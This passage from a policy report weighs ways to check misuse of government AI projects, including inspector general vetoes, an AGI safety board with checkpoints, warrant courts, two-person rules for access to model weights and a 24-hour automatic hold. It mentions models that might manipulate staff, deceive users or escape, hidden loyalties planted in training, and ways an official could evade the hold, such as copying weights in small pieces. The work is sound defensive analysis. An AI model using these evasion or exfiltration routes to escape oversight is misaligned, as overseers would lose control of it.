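But the IG would then be involved in decisions that it must later audit, a conflict that the ban on IGs running programmes helps to avoid. If the IG allowed a search about the lobbyist and the official stretched it to cover the senator's staff, the IG might have to admit in its audit that its own approval was too broad. Even if the IG had said nothing, an official accused of misuse could reply that the IG had seen the request and let it through. Another agency's IG could audit these decisions, but that would mean giving a second office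 access to the project.

A veto would also raise constitutional problems. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, calculate spending cuts that the President had to carry out unchanged. Congress could remove the Comptroller General for reasons such as inefficiency. The Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove in this way may not execute the laws, because officers have to obey whoever can dismiss them. It also said that interpreting a statute in order to carry it out is the essence of executing the law. An IG who issued binding rulings on whether searches were lawful would probably be executing the law too. Congress therefore could not give the veto to an officer whom it alone could dismiss.

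It also could not easily protect the officer from the President. The Supreme Court said in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the President must be able to dismiss at will any subordinate who exercises his executive power. The majority did not define the limits of that power. An IG who only investigates and reports can still argue that the office holds little executive power, but that argument would be much harder for an IG with a veto.

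A few possible exceptions remain. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, but it did so because of the bank's distinct history, which a new AI office could not claim. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court did not decide whether Congress may still restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a department head. Congress could try giving the veto to an inferior officer, but that officer's supervisor might be the person who gave the unlawful order.

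A veto would also give a president more reason to dismiss the IG, because replacing the IG could be the quickest way to get an operation approved.

### A board for a government AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. A civilian board of technical experts would decide whether the work could proceed, and a special inspector general could audit how the project managed its risks.

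An act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site. The project would need the board's approval at a series of checkpoints, which might include:

- before the main training of a model begins
- after that training, before developers refine the model
- before staff use the model inside the project
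- before the model receives more data, computing power or access to other systems

At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. If the team could not make the case, the project would have to wait, whereas work continues during an ordinary IG's review.

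Hastings-Woodhouse also wants people to be able to halt a training run without waiting for the board. Any member of the technical staff could do so through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The board would have the final say. The President could also order a halt, but only through the same colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection. A saboteur could abuse this arrangement, so she offers a weaker version in which staff ask for a pause and reviewers decide quickly.

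She recommends a special IG because ordinary IG offices and the GAO probably lack the technical expertise to test the project's safety methods. The special IG could recruit from organisations such as METR. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people running the project would not also be assessing its risks.

The board would judge technical safety and, as far as possible, leave the strategic use of AI to others. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's role this way partly to limit its power, but the board would then have no say over much political misuse. Suppose the board approves a model for network security research after finding that it reliably follows instructions. The official then uses it against the senator's staff, and it follows those instructions too. He might need the board's consent to connect the model to a new database of messages,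 but the board would ask whether the model could escape or deceive its users, not whether his purpose was lawful.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there is no sharp line between safety and strategy, and her report does not cover the danger of concentrated power. Congress could extend the board's authority to cover the purpose of a few dangerous actions. The board would then need lawyers as well as engineers as members.

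She suggests modelling appointments on those to the NRC and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The President nominates the safety board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. She wrote nine months before *Slaughter*, and the President could now probably dismiss at will the members of a board with binding powers.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before such a body can act. These rules could protect an approving board surprisingly well. If a five-seat board needs four votes to approve anything, a president who dismisses two members who oppose approval leaves only three, too few to approve the work until the Senate confirms at least one replacement. Congress would also have to forbid temporary appointments, or the President could fill the seats the same day. The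 drawback is that two stubborn members could block sensible work.

### Judges and commissioners

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approved the monitoring of Carter Page, consists of sitting federal judges, who normally serve for life and whom a president cannot dismiss. To monitor someone in the United States, the government must generally show probable cause to believe that the person is an agent of a foreign power. In an emergency the Attorney General can authorise surveillance at once, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for the court's approval within seven days. The government can appeal against a refusal to a special court of review and then to the Supreme Court. The target usually doesn't know about the case and so cannot appeal against an approval.

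The Department of Justice reports these results for the 257 proposed applications the court received in 2025:

| Result | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The low refusal rate alone does not show that the judges approve whatever they receive. They changed or partly refused well over a third of the proposals, and officials may avoid submitting weak ones. But the figures do not show how important the changes were. The department separately reports that the court approved 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance and modified the proposed orders in eight. Most of the negotiation therefore seems to happen over drafts, and someone who saw only the final count would think the court almost passive. Since 2015 Congress has required the courts to publish their own figures,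 which appear in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

The Page case showed that judges can approve a request that officials have described wrongly. A judge reviewing an AI search could ask for the agent's exact instructions as well as the official's description of them.

Approval can also be too broad to control individual uses. Under Section 702, a law on the surveillance of foreigners abroad, the court approves categories of intelligence and rules for handling it, and analysts choose the targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reports that the court issued three orders under this law in 2025. The targets number in the hundreds of thousands. A similar order allowing AI searches about "foreign influence" would let the official decide that the senator's staff were relevant.

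Judges would be a natural choice to approve searches of people, since they have long issued warrants. It is less clear that they could approve a training run or the transfer of a model's weights, because the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding legal cases.

Britain combines political and judicial approval in what officials call the "double lock". Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether to issue an interception warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then approve it. The commissioner checks whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners' office, to decide.

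In urgent cases, a British interception warrant takes effect before a commissioner has seen it. The commissioner must decide by the end of the third working day after the minister issues it, so a warrant issued on a Friday can run until the following Wednesday. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the interception must stop, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy the material. Outright refusals are rare, usually a handful among several thousand decisions a year.

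Britain has an extra rule for cases like the senator's. A warrant to intercept the communications of a member of Parliament normally needs the Prime Minister's approval as well as the minister's and the commissioner's. This makes it harder for a minister to spy on a rival, but it offers little protection if the Prime Minister wants the rival watched, because the commissioner is then the only independent check. A 2024 US law has a weaker safeguard, which requires FBI staff to get approval from the bureau's own deputy director before they search certain foreign intelligence data for information about an elected official.

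### The Dutch shift to oversight during an operation

The Netherlands set up a review board, the TIB, in 2018. When a minister authorises the intelligence services to hack a device or tap a cable, the three-member board checks whether the authorisation is lawful, and its decision is binding. In an urgent case the operation may start before the board has ruled, but it must stop if the board finds it unlawful. The TIB rejected roughly one request in 20 in its first year, a much higher share than the US court or the British commissioners refuse outright.

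The intelligence services complained that prior approval was too slow for cyber operations. A foreign hacking group can switch servers within hours, so it might have moved again by the time the services got permission to follow it. The technical risks of an operation could also change after it began.

A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved part of the oversight from before an operation to during it. The law covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes and expires after four years. The TIB still approves the main operation. The services may then follow a hacking group to newly discovered devices without new approval from the TIB, as long as they inform a second oversight body, the CTIVD. The CTIVD also took over the assessment of technical risks. It monitors the operation as it happens and can order the services to stop and to delete what they have collected.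 The minister can appeal against binding decisions by either body to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 over the plan because it would remove much of the check on risks before an operation began. If the check is moved, an order to stop can come too late, for example when a hacking tool damages a hospital's server in its first minute. But the old system was also limited, because a board can approve only the operation that officials describe in advance, and the actual operation may soon look different.

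This arrangement would suit an AI agent that finds new targets as it works. A judge could approve the investigation of the lobbyist, and an embedded team with the power to stop the agent could do so when it turned to the senator's staff. The team would have to react within minutes, because an agent can run many searches before a person has read the first alert. Stopping a copy of model weights halfway is a poor substitute for requiring approval first, since someone who has 60 per cent of a file may be able to get the rest another way.

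### Two people for one action

A two-person rule is faster than a court because a computer enforces it. The server that holds a model's weights could be set to release them only after two people sign the request with separate electronic keys. The US Air Force uses the same principle for its land-based nuclear missiles, which two officers must launch together. The NSA adopted a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden copied its files. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two-party authorisation for access to the weights of some models.

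The official in the original example had two engineers who both obeyed him, so their keys would have satisfied a two-person rule. At least one signatory therefore has to work outside the project's chain of command and not depend on the project's head for pay or promotion.

Suppose each of two signatories would approve an improper request 20 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, both approve it 4 per cent of the time. If the second goes along with 80 per cent of the first's improper approvals, that rises to 16 per cent.

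Letting an official choose the signatories is also dangerous. If ten people hold keys and each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to approve the misuse, the chance that at least two are willing is about 26 per cent. If a duty roster assigns two people, the chance that both are willing is 1 per cent. The system should therefore name the signatories for each shift and report every refusal to the IG, so that the official cannot keep asking until he finds a willing pair. An AI agent should not hold a key, because whoever controlled the agent could then supply one of the signatures.

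Only the President can order a nuclear attack, and missile crews check whether the order is authentic, not whether it is wise. A signatory on an AI project would need explicit authority to refuse an order that is authentic but unlawful.

Other technical limits can also allow more time to intervene. If the project limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days instead of a few hours, which is long enough for an alarm and perhaps a short IG inquiry. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the model out on a disk, and the staff who set the limit could remove it unless removing it also required two people.

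### What a veto costs

Stop power delays legitimate work as well as misuse. A hold is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of all the delays:

r × k × H > (1 − r) × c

Here r is the share of requests that are improper, k is the chance that reviewers catch an improper one, H is the harm from one misuse and c is the harm from delaying one proper request. If one request in 500 is improper and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, the hold is worthwhile when a misuse does more than about 830 times as much harm as a delay. The theft of a frontier model easily exceeds that ratio. In the earlier example, only 20 of 4 million prompts a month were improper, so holding every prompt would be worthwhile only if a misuse did over 330,000 times as much harm as a delay.

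Real emergencies raise the average harm from delay. Suppose one proper request in 100 is urgent, say because foreign hackers are attacking a hospital, and delaying it does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary delay. To justify the delays, a misuse would then have to do about 9,100 times as much harm as an ordinary delay. An exception for emergencies brings that figure back down to about 820 if no misuser exploits it, and to about 1,650 if half of them do. In this example the exception remains worthwhile until about 90 per cent of misusers claim a false emergency, which they might well do if nobody checked.

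Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people who approve an AI system's proposals may stop using their own judgement and rubber-stamp them. A duty officer who has approved 300 proper transfers in a row will probably look less closely at the next one. The IG could test approvers with invented requests, as it would test screening tools, and publish the share they caught.

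Whoever holds a veto also gains power. A board member might block a project to help a rival company, and a signatory might sell an approval to a foreign government. The *Slaughter* majority argued that officials whom the President cannot control often become more subservient to Congress instead of truly independent. This is a serious objection to a broad veto, but it has less force against a power that covers only a few actions, requires written reasons and can only stop a proposal, because the holder cannot use it to direct the model against anyone.

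### A short automatic hold

Congress has used automatic delays to prevent agencies from acting before a review is complete. When a company protests a federal contract to the GAO, the agency must normally pause the award or the work. Before Congress created this rule in 1984, agencies often rushed ahead after a protest, knowing it would soon be too late to undo the contract. An official misusing AI has the same incentive to finish before anyone can intervene.

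The Army challenged the rule in a dispute over sewer repairs at West Point. The Third Circuit upheld it in *Ameron, Inc. v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1987), even though *Bowsher* had forbidden the Comptroller General, who ran the GAO, to exercise executive power. He could lengthen or shorten the pause, which then normally lasted 90 days, but only to fit the time his review required. He could not choose what the Army bought, and his recommendation was not binding. The Army could lift the pause in "urgent and compelling circumstances", and it conceded that Congress could have imposed a fixed pause.

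The government disputed the ruling, arguing in the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* that the rule let an agent of Congress intervene in the execution of the law. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1988 without deciding it. The pause still exists and can now last up to 100 days, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Agencies can still override it, but companies can challenge the override in court. *Federal Circuit Rejects Proposed Heightened Standard for Challenging CICA Stay Overrides* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that an appeals court recently declined to set a stricter test for those challenges.

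An AI project could use a much shorter version. Congress would list a few actions whose harm is hard to undo, and the project's computers would hold each one for up to 24 hours while a judge and an on-duty member of a board like Hastings-Woodhouse's reviewed it. The board's remit would be widened to cover the purpose of these actions.

| Held action | Reviewer | If nobody decides within 24 hours | Emergency exception |
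|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights outside the project | Duty board member | It stays blocked | Only to a backup site the board has already approved |
| Searching for a legislator, judge, journalist or candidate, or their staff | Surveillance court judge | It stays blocked | The Attorney General may allow it to save a life, and a judge reviews it the next day |
| Switching off a safeguard or replacing the approved model | Duty board member | It stays blocked | Staff may return to an earlier approved version |
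| Attacking a computer network outside an approved operation | Duty board member | It goes ahead, and the intelligence committees receive notice | The Secretary may act against an attack in progress |

A request would go through these steps:

1. The official states the purpose, the target and the legal authority. The system freezes the action and sends a copy of the request to the IG's log store.
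2. Two people sign, one of them from outside the project. If either refuses, the action stops there and the IG learns of the refusal.
3. The reviewer approves or refuses, with written reasons. The IG's duty officer may send the reviewer relevant facts but has no vote.
4. The agency may appeal against a judge's refusal to the court of review. The President may overrule the board member, but only by signing an order that describes the action, and the system immediately sends a copy to the intelligence committees.
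5. Within 30 days, the IG audits every emergency use and every presidential order, along with a random sample of ordinary approvals.

The President's power to overrule the board member makes the design weaker but probably easier to defend in court, because the President keeps control of the executive branch. The arrangement resembles the law on covert action, which requires a written presidential finding and a report to Congress. A network attack goes ahead by default because a hold on military operations is the kind of hold a court would be most likely to object to.

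If the official told an agent at 7 p.m. to read messages from the senator's staff, the system would freeze the first search before it ran. The outside signatory would see that the approved case covered only the lobbyist and would probably refuse to sign. If both people signed anyway, a judge would read the request that night. By 8 p.m. the agent would have copied nothing, whereas it might have finished the job if only an embedded team had been watching. A vague approval would also do less damage, because the judge could question the official while the search was still frozen.

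The hold helps most against fast misuse. Suppose the system recognises 80 per cent of the improper actions on the list, and the signatories and reviewer together refuse three-quarters of those. They would prevent 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent, of the improper actions, because the harm cannot begin during the hold. If the agent started at once and someone stopped it a day later, the same detection and willingness to act would prevent only about 9 per cent of misuses when the window for stopping them averages 13 hours.

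An official would try to keep his action off the list. He might search for the senator's staff by their job titles, or copy the weights in thousands of small pieces. The system would have to check search results as well as search terms, and count the total data leaving the project. A hidden loyalty might avoid the hold completely, because an insider could plant it during a training run that the board had already approved. Preventing that would depend on the board's earlier checkpoints and the project's tests of the finished model.

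The IG's later audit would be the main protection against abuse of the emergency exceptions. If the Attorney General allowed 40 urgent searches in a year and a judge later rejected 30, the IG could report the pattern and recommend that Congress narrow the exception. The IG would have no decisions of its own to defend, because it would have approved none of the searches.
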